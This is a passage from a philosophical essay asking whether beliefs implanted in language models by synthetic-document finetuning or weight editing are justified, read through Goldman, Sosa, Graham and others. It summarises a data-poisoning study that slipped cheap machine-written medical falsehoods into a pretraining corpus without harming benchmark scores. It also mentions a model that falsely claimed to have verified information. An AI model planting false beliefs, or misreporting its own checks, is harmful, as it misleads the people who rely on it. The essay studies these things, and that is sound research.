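Even if training is a response to evidence, the model no longer has that evidence when someone asks it a question. People often lose their evidence too, and Alvin Goldman used this as an objection to internalism in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). In his example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. She still believes what she read, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across nothing else on the subject. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified because of how she acquired it.

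In another version of the case, Sally read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid she had no good reason to trust, and has since forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is unjustified and that forgetting its source doesn't change this. But if the two Sallys are now mentally alike, mentalism implies that they are equally justified. Goldman's intuition about them therefore counts against mentalism, even though the usual intuition about Norma and Vicki favours it.

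The deceived BRICS model is closer to a Sally who read a perfect forgery of the *Times* than to either original Sally, because its documents were fabricated but need not have looked like a tabloid. This Sally was as careful as the one who read the real article, so if justification depends on past care, the two are equally justified. The deceived model and its accurate twin are equally justified on the same condition, because their training matched at every step. A theory that treats the model and its twin differently would have to consider who actually wrote the documents, which is an external matter.

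The tabloid case is more relevant to models whose documents showed signs of fabrication. A model trained on reports full of placeholders might later give the date confidently, with no record that anything had looked wrong. If the tabloid-reading Sally is unjustified, that model is plausibly unjustified too.

### What the replies to Goldman imply for models

One reply is that present memory seemings are enough for justification. If vividness and confidence can justify a belief, as Feldman and Conee suggest, Sally's belief is justified. But then the tabloid-reading Sally becomes justified as soon as she forgets her source, and forgetting a source doesn't seem to improve a belief. If a model's confident and detailed answers are the equivalent of a vivid recollection, the deceived BRICS model is justified too. An edited model that can produce a new association but few supporting details is more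 like the Hilary with the faint memory. This reply therefore gives a stronger case for justification after SDF than after editing, but it also implies that sufficiently thorough brainwashing can produce justified beliefs.

*Conservatism* is more lenient still. On this view, holding a belief gives a person some justification for keeping it, as long as she has no particular reason to give it up. This fits Sally's case, since nobody can keep track of the sources of everything they believe. It also means that any implanted belief the model really holds has some justification, however it got there, unless the model retains a defeater, as the gravity model does.

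Conservatism faces a problem when training reverses a belief. The Kansas model believed before fine-tuning that voters had rejected the amendment, and afterward it believed the opposite. Conservatism implies that the model was justified in continuing to hold each belief once it had it. But if training is not a response to evidence, the model had no reason to switch from one to the other. Conservatism would then allow a brainwasher to make any belief justified just by instilling it.

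Michael Huemer's *The Problem of Memory Knowledge* (1999) avoids this result by holding that a remembered belief is justified only if the person had adequate justification for adopting it and has been justified in retaining it ever since. Retaining the belief is justified if memory is working normally and no reason to revise it turns up. The Sally who read the *Times* meets both conditions, but the Sally who read the tabloid lacked adequate justification for adopting her belief.

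A model that gets no further training easily meets the retention condition, because its weights stay fixed. Whether its belief is justified therefore depends on whether training can be a proper way to acquire a belief. If it can, and the documents gave no sign of fabrication, the deceived BRICS model and its twin are both justified. If training is a kind of brainwashing, neither is justified, even though the twin learned from genuine reports.

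Calling training brainwashing has implausible consequences, because pretraining also works by adjusting weights to predict text. If no belief acquired in this way is justified, then models are not justified in believing that Paris is the capital of France, and implanted falsehoods are no less justified than what models learned in pretraining. Hila might accept that. But someone who thinks that ordinary training can produce justified beliefs and SDF can't has to explain the difference.

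The developer's intention to deceive is one difference, but it lies outside the model, so an internalist can't use it. A more promising difference is that SDF trains the model on thousands of one-sided documents about a single claim, which sounds like indoctrination. But a developer who implants a true claim also uses one-sided documents, so if one-sidedness is the problem, the May bridge model's belief is as bad as the September model's.

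Huemer's theory may also allow more implanted beliefs than it first appears to. To handle the case of a person who came into existence five minutes ago with a full set of apparent memories, he allows that seeming to remember something can itself be a proper way of coming to believe it. If a model can seem to remember Indonesia's withdrawal from the BRICS queue, it might acquire the belief properly in that way, whatever we think of its training. The drawback is that a brainwashed man with convincing false memories would also have acquired his beliefs properly.

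### Moon's demon for internalists

Most of these replies allow stored or past states to help justify a present belief. In *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012), Andrew Moon argues that internalists who allow this face a demon problem of their own. *Moderate* internalists hold that unconscious states, such as stored beliefs, can help justify conscious ones, and *historical* internalists say the same of past states. Only *strong* internalists, who count just present conscious states, avoid the problem, and Moon considers their view radical.

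Moon argues against moderate internalism by imagining a twin of Augustine who shares all of Augustine's conscious states for 76 years but has no unconscious ones. Whenever the twin seems to recall something, a demon creates a new conscious belief in him. Life feels the same to both men, and their conscious beliefs seem equally justified, so Moon concludes that Augustine's unconscious states contribute nothing to the justification of his conscious beliefs.

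Kevin McCain objected that the twin is impossible, because nobody can have a conscious belief without some unconscious dispositions and concepts. Moon, in *The New Evil Demon, a Frankfurt-style Counterfactual Intervener*, replied that the demon can keep whatever unconscious states the conscious ones require and delete the rest. The deleted states would still include most of the stored beliefs that moderate internalists treat as reasons or defeaters.

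If we let a model's activations stand in for conscious states, a developer could do something similar to the September bridge model. Each unit in a network passes on its activation multiplied by a weight. If a unit's activation is zero throughout an answer, the developer can change its outgoing weights without affecting that answer. Suppose the model's beliefs about the ferry depend on such weights, and she erases those beliefs by changing the weights. The model still gives the same date, and by Moon's reasoning it is no less justified in doing so, which means the stored details that seemed to support the date were never relevant to its justification.

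*The New Evil Demon Problem for Internalists* (Poudineh, 2021) finds a gap in the argument about Augustine, because two people can be equally justified by different evidence. Augustine has his stored beliefs, while his twin has conscious beliefs with the same contents, supplied by the demon. Even if the two are equally justified, that would not show that stored beliefs contribute nothing to justification. This objection is weaker for the bridge model, because the developer erases the stored beliefs and puts nothing in their place.

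Another of Moon's cases amounts to three seconds of brainwashing. Melissa has been outside all day and believes she is looking at a beautiful sunset. She can't tell a sunset from a sunrise by sight, but she has a stored belief that it is evening. A demon deletes the stored belief, sustains her belief about the sunset himself, and puts everything back three seconds later. Her experience never changes. Moon finds it intuitive that she is justified throughout. McCain thinks she isn't, because she has temporarily lost an essential part of her evidence. For those three seconds, she is like someone who has just woken up with no idea of the time and takes what she sees for a sunset. Poudineh agrees with McCain.

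Moon replies that Melissa may have more in common with people who have forgotten their evidence, whom many philosophers count as justified. He also doubts that a stored belief must be accessible to count toward justification. Suppose the demon leaves Melissa's stored belief alone but would distract her if she started to recall it, which she never does. The belief is now inaccessible, but it is hard to see how the demon's unused plan could make her less justified.

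Moon doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Strong internalism implies that the person who has just woken up is justified as well, which Moon finds counterintuitive. He also expects McCain not to share his intuitions about the new cases. Moon's conclusion is also hard to accept when the stored belief is a defeater. In one of his examples, Dainis looks at some widgets in a factory and believes they are red, although the foreman recently told him red lights are shining on them. If only conscious states count, Dainis is justified as long as he isn't thinking about what the foreman said, and so is the gravity model whenever its knowledge of the true law is inactive.

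## What reliabilism says about the deceived model

Internalists disagree about Dainis and the gravity model, but they all hold that a belief's justification depends on the believer's mental states, present or past. On Goldman's reliabilism, it depends on how the belief was formed. *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* (Sosa 1991) quotes a 1979 passage in which Goldman calls his theory *historical* and contrasts it with *current time-slice* theories, on which justification depends only on what is true of the believer at the time. On a historical theory, the Sally who read the tabloid stays unjustified after she forgets it.

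A model's history is its training, so extending Goldman's theory to models requires asking how reliably that training produced true beliefs.

### Learning a claim and retrieving it

Two processes produce the September bridge model's answer. Training gave the model the belief, and a later computation retrieves it when someone asks. The retrieval seems to work very well, since Slocum and colleagues' models kept to their implanted answers in many different tests. One might think that such dependable retrieval is enough to justify the answer.

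On Goldman's theory, a belief reached by reasoning is justified only if the beliefs it started from were justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he set different standards for processes that start from beliefs and processes that don't. Vision doesn't start from beliefs, so it has to produce mostly true ones. Memory and deduction do start from beliefs, and it would be odd to call deduction unreliable because somebody fed it false premises. They only need to be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that they produce mostly true beliefs when they start from true ones. Grundmann applies the same rule to inference in *New Lessons from Old Demons*, where he says that reliabilists accept a conclusion as justified if a conditionally reliable inference leads to it from reliably formed beliefs.

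Some arithmetic shows why good retrieval can't repair bad training. Suppose that a fraction *s* of what a model has stored about a subject is true, and that retrieval passes on a stored belief unchanged with probability *c*. Leaving aside garbled answers that happen to be right, the fraction of true answers is

s × c

If *s* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.99, about 94 per cent of the answers are true. If *s* is 0, none are, and better retrieval only makes the model give false answers more consistently. The problem extends to whatever the model infers from an implanted belief. The model that built the Fibonacci effect into a trading algorithm may have reasoned well from Dr Marconi's findings, but its conclusions are no better justified than its belief in those findings.

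A network computes each answer afresh from its weights, so it may be a mistake to picture it as storing beliefs and looking them up. The model might instead form its belief about the bridge only when it answers. In that case, the process doesn't start from a belief, so it has to meet the stricter standard of producing mostly true answers. Whether it does still depends on the weights, which depend on the documents.

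Goldman's condition on defeaters requires that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led her to drop the belief. The gravity model fails this condition because it still had knowledge of the true law. A model that has a web search tool and doesn't use it may also fail, provided that the search results are mostly accurate. Feldman and Conee would say that this model doesn't have the evidence yet. On Goldman's condition, two copies of the same weights could differ in whether their belief is justified because only one of them can search.

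### Counting true and false beliefs

Goldman's main test is the proportion of true beliefs among those that a process produces:

r = true beliefs / beliefs produced

How reliable a model's training is depends heavily on which beliefs we count. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model. If all 40 took hold, the fine-tuning run as a whole produced 20 true beliefs out of 40, while the part that used false documents produced none out of 20. The model had also learned a great deal from ordinary text by the same basic method of predicting the next word. Suppose, for illustration, that it acquired 9,960 beliefs from that text and that 95 per cent of them are true.

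| Process | True beliefs | Beliefs produced | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the false documents | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on all the synthetic documents | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| All training by predicting text | 9,482 | 10,000 | about 0.95 |

Each false implant belongs to all three rows. It is unjustified if we use either of the first two and justified if we use the last. With the last row, if a process has to be right at least 90 per cent of the time, the developer could raise the number of false implants from 20 to as many as 555 without *r* falling below that threshold, and all of them would count as justified.

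The counts are uncertain too. Documents about Indonesia and BRICS convey many beliefs besides the one about the withdrawal, including true ones about which countries belong to the bloc. They may also produce false beliefs that nobody meant to implant. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF made models much more likely to believe that invented things, such as minerals, were real.

The broad description weakens the comparison with Vicki, because nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, whereas the bridge model's developer falsified documents about only one subject. If "learning from text" is the right description, the argument against reliabilism fails here because its second step is false of this model. The September model is then like the commuter who trusts a stopped station clock, whom reliabilists already count as justified.

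### The generality problem

The difficulty of choosing among such descriptions is called the *generality problem*. We can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and how often the process yields the truth depends on the description. Sosa explains what goes wrong at both extremes. If a description fits only a single belief, *r* is 1 when that belief is true, so every true belief is justified. If the description is as broad as "perception", it groups a glimpse through fog with a long look in daylight. Goldman himself pointed out the problem in 1979, and Feldman later developed it into an objection.

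Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, says that philosophers have run several problems together under the name "new evil demon problem". A reliabilist has to specify which process to assess, over what period, and in which possible worlds. All three questions arise for a language model. We could assess its last training run or all its training since pretraining began, and we could consider only the documents as they actually were or also as they might have been.

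A developer has the code for the training procedure T, whereas nobody can write down exactly what happens in a person's brain when she learns from a newspaper. But the code doesn't settle the choice, because the same T gives a ratio of 0, 0.5 or 0.95 depending on the documents. Goldman requires only conditional reliability of processes that start from the believer's own beliefs, which can themselves be justified or unjustified. T probably is conditionally reliable, since accurate documents mostly produce accurate beliefs, but this lenient standard doesn't apply to it because documents are not beliefs of the model. Training is more like vision in this respect, and has to produce mostly true beliefs from the documents it is actually given.

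Another option is to identify the process by its source. The 20 true and 20 false claims in the study came from the same method of writing documents, so on this approach *r* is 0.5. Counting only the false half seems illegitimate, because it selects the results by whether they are true. But if a developer used the method only for falsehoods, *r* would be 0 without any such selection. Reliabilists already identify processes by source when they say that Jones shouldn't take the notorious liar's word. That example may be appealing partly because "notorious" suggests that Jones could have known better, which the deceived model could not.

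A reliabilist might also object that the process should be something in the believer, which excludes who wrote the documents. We would then describe the process by features that affect the model, such as being trained on many detailed and consistent reports of a recent event. The ratio would then depend on how many reports of that sort are accurate. None are in the developer's batch, but perhaps most are in all the text that models learn from. Goldman's formula, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, requires reliability in "the kind of environment" where the belief was formed, but choosing a kind of environment raises the same problem as choosing how to describe the process.

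No single description of the process seems privileged for models. The one based on sources is perhaps the best motivated, because a process that gets its documents from a fabricator is unreliable in any ordinary sense. It implies that the deceived BRICS model is unjustified and its accurate twin is justified, although they have the same weights. This result conflicts with the demon intuition, and reliabilists have tried several ways of avoiding it.

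### Reliability in normal worlds

In 1986 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable in *normal worlds*, possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Because we believe that perception is generally accurate, it is accurate in normal worlds by definition. Vicki forms her beliefs by perception, so on this view they are justified even though her own world is abnormal.

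We also generally believe that detailed reports of public events are mostly right. If the deceived BRICS model's process was learning from such reports, that process is reliable in normal worlds, and the model is as justified as its twin. If the process was learning from text that another model wrote, it is unclear whether the model is justified, because people have no settled general belief about how accurate such text is.

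Graham collects the reasons the theory failed, including several that Goldman gave when he abandoned it two years later. The theory doesn't specify which general beliefs define a normal world, whose beliefs they are, or what happens when they change. Some of these beliefs might be foolish. They might also contradict each other, in which case there would be no normal worlds and no justified beliefs. The question of change is a practical one for language models, because if the public came to distrust online text, a model trained years earlier could lose its justification even though its documents hadn't changed.

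The theory also faces a counterexample, which Goldman credits to Cohen. In an imagined world, clairvoyance waves work like light, and the inhabitants use them to form accurate beliefs. Because clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, their beliefs are unjustified on this theory, which seems wrong. A model might similarly learn in a way that works well but that our general beliefs give us no reason to trust.

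### Strong and weak justification

Goldman next proposed, in 1988, two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified if it comes from a process that is reliable where the believer is. It is *weakly* justified if it comes from an unreliable process but the believer is blameless, because she doesn't believe the process is unreliable and has no available way of finding out. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's are weakly justified.

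On the source-based description, the BRICS twin is strongly justified and the deceived model is weakly justified, as long as the model can't discover what happened. If the model had a search tool, it might not be even weakly justified.

Laurence BonJour objected that this doesn't capture the intuition, which is that Vicki is at least as justified as Norma, not merely that she is justified in some sense. On Goldman's definitions no belief can be both strongly and weakly justified, so the two BRICS models, with identical weights, have no kind of justification in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers repairing this by calling any blameless belief weakly justified, whether or not the process that produced it was reliable. Both models would then have weak justification, but so would anyone whose captors had brainwashed him.

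Sosa also finds a gap in the definition of blamelessness. Someone might believe that her belief came from one bad process when it really came from another, which she has never thought about. She counts as weakly justified because she has no view about the process that actually produced the belief, yet she keeps a belief that she herself thinks is badly formed. A language model could easily be in this position. The BRICS model may believe that its information ends in 2023 and conclude that anything it says about 2025 is a guess. Its claim about 2025 actually came from fine-tuning on invented documents, but the model would hardly be blameless if it kept believing the claim while taking it for a guess. Sosa's amended definition deals with such cases by requiring that the believer not regard the belief as badly formed, whatever she thinks produced it.

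Another of Sosa's examples shows that weak justification leaves out something important. Demons throw dice to decide which beliefs to put in a man's head, and by a huge coincidence he ends up with a coherent set, including beliefs about how trustworthy his faculties are. But the beliefs don't fit his experiences. For example, he believes he is looking at a lump of coal when he seems to see a snowball. He can't tell that his beliefs are badly formed, so they are weakly justified, but something is plainly wrong inside him that is not wrong with Vicki. A developer could imitate the demons by choosing claims at random and editing them directly into a model's weights. The model wouldn't know, and weak justification would not distinguish it from a model that learned the same claims from thousands of consistent reports.

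### Apt and adroit belief

Sosa's own solution uses *intellectual virtues*, competences that mostly lead to the truth in some field. In Graham's account of the version from the early 2000s, a belief is *apt-justified* if it comes from a competence that is reliable in the believer's own world, and *adroit-justified* if it comes from one that is reliable in our actual world. Vicki's vision is unreliable in the vat but would be reliable here, so her beliefs are adroit-justified but not apt-justified.

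The distinction between apt and adroit justification was made for victims in other possible worlds, and it can't help a model that someone has deceived in ours. The two definitions are equivalent when the believer's world is the actual world. The September model's belief is therefore justified in both senses if the relevant competence is learning from text in general, and in neither if it is learning from fabricated reports.

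Graham objects more generally that "our actual world" refers to whichever world the speaker is in, so whether a belief can truly be called justified depends on who is speaking. We can truly say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, but she can't truly say so herself. The BRICS models would produce a similar result if reports of the relevant kind were mostly invented in our world and mostly genuine in the twin's. The twin's developer could then truly call the deceived model justified, but our developer could not truly say this of the same model. They would not be contradicting each other, which is hard to believe.

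In Juan Comesaña's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, "justified" sometimes means that the process is reliable where the believer is, and sometimes that it would be reliable here. Goldman replied that ordinary people don't make such relative assessments. That is a fair criticism of a theory about what people mean when they talk about each other, but it has less force for models, since people have no settled way of talking about whether a model's beliefs are justified. Comesaña's version still doesn't resolve the difficulty about a model deceived in our own world.

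The earlier version in Sosa's 1991 chapter does better here because it makes justification relative to an *environment*, which can be much smaller than a world. A person has a virtue relative to an environment if her inner nature would make her mostly right there, even if she is now somewhere else. A model that has learned to extract facts from honest reporting has a virtue relative to honest reporting, and it keeps that virtue when a developer gives it invented reports. On this view, the deceived BRICS model is justified relative to an honest press and unjustified relative to the developer's documents.

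Sosa adds that the believer must not be grossly defective compared with some group, normally humanity. A person who overlooked unfilled placeholders in report after report would be a strikingly poor judge of documents, but overlooking them may be normal among language models. The verdict on a model trained on careless forgeries therefore depends on whether we compare it with people or with other models, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

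Graham also doubts that being reliable elsewhere explains anything. The Scottish banknotes in his wallet would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café. Similarly, it is unclear why a model should have any justification for believing dishonest reports just because it would have been right about honest ones.

### Whether training selects for truth

Graham's own answer starts from biological functions. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. In general, something has the function of doing F if it exists partly because earlier things of its kind did F. A heart in a surgeon's dish can still beat as it should with no blood to pump, and a car on a garage lift can be in perfect order without transporting anyone.

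Graham thinks that human perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, and he distinguishes grades of *warrant*, his word for justification. A perceptual belief has the lowest grade if a system with that function produced it while working normally. It has the next grade if the system was also in normal conditions, the kind in which it acquired its function. Vicki's beliefs have only the lowest grade because her visual system, like the car on the lift, is working normally but isn't in normal conditions. This answers the question about banknotes, because what counts as working normally for her visual system depends on how it produced true beliefs in the past. Her beliefs therefore meet a standard connected with truth even in the vat.

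On Graham's account, trial-and-error learning can produce functions as well as evolution can, so training might too. But a pretrained network has the weights it has because earlier adjustments improved its predictions of text. That suggests that its function is to predict text, and that being right about the world is a by-product, as thumping is a by-product of the heart's pumping blood.

The conclusion is too quick, because evolution doesn't favour truth as such either. Graham mentions that a rabbit's sense of danger may be wrong most of the time, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. He still thinks natural selection favoured reliability in much of human perception. Training can likewise favour reliability in a model where being right about the world helped it predict text. Whatever leads a network to give Paris as the capital of France survived training because it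 predicted text well, and it did so because people who write about France mostly get its capital right. This explanation fails for popular misconceptions and for the September date, which survived because it matched invented reports.

Graham's lowest grade, however, depends on the system that formed the belief, not on whether the belief helped. Vicki's visual system had its function before she formed any belief about the duck. We would need to find a system in the model that had acquired the function of producing true beliefs before fine-tuning began. The obvious candidate is the training rule, but it isn't part of the network and pretraining doesn't change it. Developers kept using the rule because it produced useful models, and those models were useful partly because they were accurate, so producing true beliefs could be part of the rule's function. The case is stronger for chatbots whose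 human raters rewarded truthful answers, although raters can only reward what they take to be true.

Graham also excludes devices grafted onto a brain, however accurate, unless the person acquired them in a way that gives them a function *for that person*. Direct editing of a model's weights looks like a graft, but SDF looks less like one because it uses the same kind of training that produced the rest of the network.

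If we grant all this, the deceived BRICS model has the lowest grade of warrant, and its accurate twin has that grade and more. This answers BonJour better than Goldman does, because the two models at least share one kind of justification. But the case for a truth function is plausible only for chatbots, and weak for a network that has only learned to continue text.

An internalist still won't be satisfied, because Graham accepts that if a perceptual system had never been reliable in the conditions that formed it, its beliefs would have no warrant, even if it were an exact duplicate of ours. A model trained on false text from the beginning might be such a system. Graham concludes that reliabilists who tried to show that every duplicate's beliefs are as warranted as ours were attempting the impossible.

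### Reliability as a disposition

The replies so far either change where we measure reliability or divide justification into kinds. Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that neither is necessary, because reliability is a disposition, and things can have dispositions that they never display. A vase is still fragile if a sorcerer protects it with a spell whenever someone strikes it, and an honest woman is still honest if a villain controls her mind and makes her lie whenever she speaks. Vicki's belief-forming processes are likewise disposed to produce true beliefs in the right circumstances, but the supercomputer prevents them from doing so. They are therefore reliable, and the simplest form of reliabilism already implies that she is justified.

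By the same argument, learning from text is disposed to produce true beliefs, and the developer's invented reports merely stop it from doing so. The September model would then be justified after all.

Madison thinks that this changes the theory without admitting it. A vase's fragility depends largely on what it is made of, but a process's reliability also depends on its surroundings, so two exact duplicates can differ in reliability. Baysan says that a reliable process yields true beliefs "in the right circumstances", but someone has to specify those circumstances, and they will presumably exclude demons. We are then again measuring reliability in circumstances other than the believer's own.

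Madison also imagines a demon that deceives Vicki's counterparts in every possible world where they exist. Her processes could then never produce true beliefs, so it seems odd to say they are disposed to. This argument doesn't apply to the bridge model, because the developer could have trained it on accurate reports.

The comparison with the vase has a different weakness in the model's case. The sorcerer interferes with the vase to stop it from breaking, but the developer lets the training procedure work as it always does, and it makes the model believe what the documents presuppose. This looks more like a successful disposition to copy documents, accurate or not, than a blocked disposition to produce true beliefs. Egregious falsehoods are harder to implant than plausible ones, which is slight evidence of a bias towards the truth. But that bias comes from what the model already believes,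 and it doesn't protect against a plausible falsehood such as a wrong date for a bridge.

Madison's last objection is that the proposal takes away reliabilists' simple explanation of why justification matters, which is that justified beliefs are more likely to be true. That explanation no longer works if a process can count as reliable when everything it produces is false. Madison calls this a major strike against the proposal, though not a decisive one.

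### Excuse without justification

Some philosophers accept that the deceived are not justified and try to explain why they seem to be. The reliabilists among them, including Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor, usually say that Vicki is *rational*, but that being rational is different from having a good route to the truth. Grundmann suggests that a demon's victim might be justified in believing that her beliefs are justified, even though they are not. We might be responding to this second belief when we judge her justified. Grundmann's victim reaches it by introspection and a priori argument. SDF models seem poorly placed to do the same, since they can rarely identify what they have recently learned.

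Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn go further. As Graham reports their view, a belief is justified only if it is knowledge, so no false belief is justified, and Vicki is merely blameless. This view is simple to apply to the September model. The date is wrong, so the belief is unjustified, and we don't have to measure *r* or choose a description of the training. But the view also implies that the commuter who trusts a stopped clock is unjustified, as was the eighteenth-century physicist who believed Newton, and many people will reject the view for that reason.

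In *The Externalist's Demon*, Littlejohn argues for treating mistakes this way. Someone who settles a question thinks she has enough to stop inquiring. If she later finds out that she was wrong, she concludes that what she had wasn't good enough. On this view, a defective justification isn't a justification at all. Robert Audi, whom Littlejohn quotes, compares the victim of a vivid hallucination to a surgeon who does everything anyone could expect and still loses the patient. We approve of what the surgeon did, and don't merely excuse it.

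Littlejohn accommodates this by distinguishing whether the *believer* is justified, which depends on how well she used what she had, from whether the *belief* is justified, which can depend on facts she had no access to. Vicki might be justified in believing that there is a duck even though her belief is not justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel deny that this is possible, because "she is justified in believing it" logically implies "her belief is justified".

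For language models, it is useful to separate whether a belief is badly formed from whether the believer is excused, even if the separation strains ordinary English. Calling a model's belief badly formed describes its training and doesn't suppose that the model could be blamed for anything. Saying that the model is excused does seem to suppose this. We don't say that a thermometer has an excuse for giving the wrong temperature, because we don't blame thermometers, and it isn't clear that blaming a language model makes sense either.

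The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that excuses are only for people who are capable of meeting the standard, which leaves out infants and victims of brainwashing. We don't excuse a baby for a false belief, because we never held the baby to the standard. A model during training is in much the same position, since it cannot reject a document.

When the model answers a question, it can check a claim against more information, including its other beliefs and whatever is in the context window. We can then ask, without bringing in blame, whether it did as well as a good reasoner would have done with the same information. The September model meets this standard if someone asks for the date and nothing it has access to suggests a problem. The Kansas model does worse, because it claimed to have verified information when it should have admitted doubt.

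If that is all an excuse is for a model, it is close to what Cohen meant by justification, which was how well someone has pursued the truth given what she had to go on. Both sides can then agree that the September model responded properly and that its training misled it. They still disagree about whether the model should have the belief. On Littlejohn's view it should not, because the bridge reopened in May.

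## Corpora that are false throughout

Unlike the September model, which is wrong about one bridge, Vicki is wrong about nearly everything around her. To put a model in a position more like hers, a developer would have to train it from scratch on a misleading body of text.

A training corpus could mislead in several ways. It might contain a few false pages among millions of accurate ones. Its authors might have done their best but made claims that later discoveries disproved. They might have written, knowingly or not, in ways that helped one group dominate another. Or someone might have invented everything in it, including the places and the people. Whether the resulting beliefs are justified, and even whether they are false, depends on which of these happened.

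### A few false pages

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how little false text it takes to affect a model. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public collection of text for pretraining, with machine-written articles containing medical falsehoods, then trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens with misinformation about vaccines raised harmful medical content in the model's output by 4.8 per cent. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that share is a million tokens, or about 2,000 articles, which the team generated for five dollars.

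The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. However, checking the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content.

For a reliabilist, whether a poisoned model's false belief is justified again depends on how broadly we describe its training. Poison amounting to one token in 100,000 hardly affects the reliability of learning from text in general, but it matters more if we describe the process as learning about vaccines. If, for illustration, one token in 10,000 concerns vaccines, the poison makes up a tenth of the training text on that subject.

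An internalist will point to the other nine-tenths of the documents. Someone who reads nine sound articles and one bad one, and believes the bad one, has good evidence against her belief, whereas Vicki has none. It is also doubtful that the poisoned models had a stable belief about vaccines. A modest rise in harmful content could come from a model that sometimes gives the false answer and sometimes the true one.

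### Text that has gone out of date

A corpus could instead be wrong about a subject throughout because nobody knew better when it was written. In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), Goldman describes a scientifically benighted culture, ancient or medieval, whose members rely on astrology and oracles and have never thought of statistics or experiments. One of them reads the zodiac in the approved way and forms a belief about who will win a coming battle. Goldman is inclined to call the belief unjustified because the method is bad, but also to call it justified because the man has no reason to distrust the method and no way of discovering a better one. He concludes that the belief is weakly but not strongly justified.

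The astrologer is worse off than Vicki in one respect, because his way of forming beliefs would fail anywhere, while hers would work well in a real park. A model trained on his culture's writings could pick up false claims from them, and it might also learn to cast horoscopes and so produce new false beliefs.

Developers have trained models on old text, although not as old as that. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and law reports. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The two are more like matched models whose developers varied a whole corpus instead of one claim. They are not internal duplicates, since their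 weights differ completely.

The modern twin did better on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The rest of the gap cannot safely be attributed to false beliefs, because software transcribed the old pages from scans, often badly. In separate experiments, training on such transcriptions was only 30 per cent as effective as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70 per cent.

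A more direct way to test what the model has learned is to measure how much a description of an event surprises it. If the model gives a description probability P, and the description is *n* bytes long (roughly, *n* letters), then

surprise = −log₂ P / *n*

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, and each extra tenth of a bit per byte makes a 100-letter description about a thousand times less probable. Levine and colleagues calculated it for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

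Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same pattern in TypewriterLM, a model they trained on text from 1700 to 1913, but no such rise in a modern model. They also asked several historical models to explain and date particular events. A conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some further information for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 per cent. For events after the cutoff, no model exceeded 0.1 per cent.

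Some later information gets past the cutoffs. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and of the division of Germany after it. TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this information to a periodical that began before 1913, because the library had catalogued later volumes under the date of the first. Talkie's developers avoided the most accurate transcription systems, which are modern AI models, because these sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages.

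These experiments mostly measure ignorance. A model that has no information about the Civil Rights Act has no false beliefs about it. The equivalent of the demon's victim would be a model that believes things its sources believed but that later turned out to be wrong, such as superseded medical theories. The published measurements don't test for this.

There is some anecdotal evidence of false beliefs. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie doubts that there will be a second world war and pictures 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A careful newspaper reader in 1930 could reasonably have believed the same. If talkie had no other evidence, an internalist could call its beliefs false but justified, like those of the eighteenth-century physicist who accepted Newton's theory. But the model also learned some details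 of the Second World War from text that the filter missed. If it can recall them, it has evidence against its forecast.

Telling the model today's date also gives it a defeater. Someone who wakes from a century-long sleep and learns the year should become less sure about who is in government and how people travel, though not about the boiling point of water. A model that is told it is 2026 and still describes the latest ocean liners with full confidence is not responding well to that information.

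Other outdated beliefs may not be false. Suppose a model trained on text from 1930 names Herbert Hoover as the president. Its belief is true if it is about 1930, but false if it is about the time of the question, even though nobody deceived the model and no author made a mistake. It's hard to say which time the belief is about, because nothing in training indicated when people would use the model.

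A developer can't get the same effect by telling a modern model to answer as though it were 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. Unlike Goldman's astrologer, the prompted model still has the knowledge that would defeat an outdated belief, so it is closer to playing a role than to holding the belief.

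### Srinivasan's case of the deceived wife

The people who wrote old science books were mostly trying to get things right. Other texts are wrong because their errors are useful to somebody. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) argues that people's intuitions about deception change when the deception serves a system of oppression. Externalism is the denial of internalism, so it includes reliabilism.

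The most relevant of Srinivasan's cases here concerns Radha, who lives in rural India and whose husband regularly beats her. He tells her it is her fault for not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends agree, and nobody she knows has ever said otherwise. Radha has thought about this thoroughly and has concluded that wives deserve to be beaten when they misbehave. Is she justified in believing that she deserves to be beaten?

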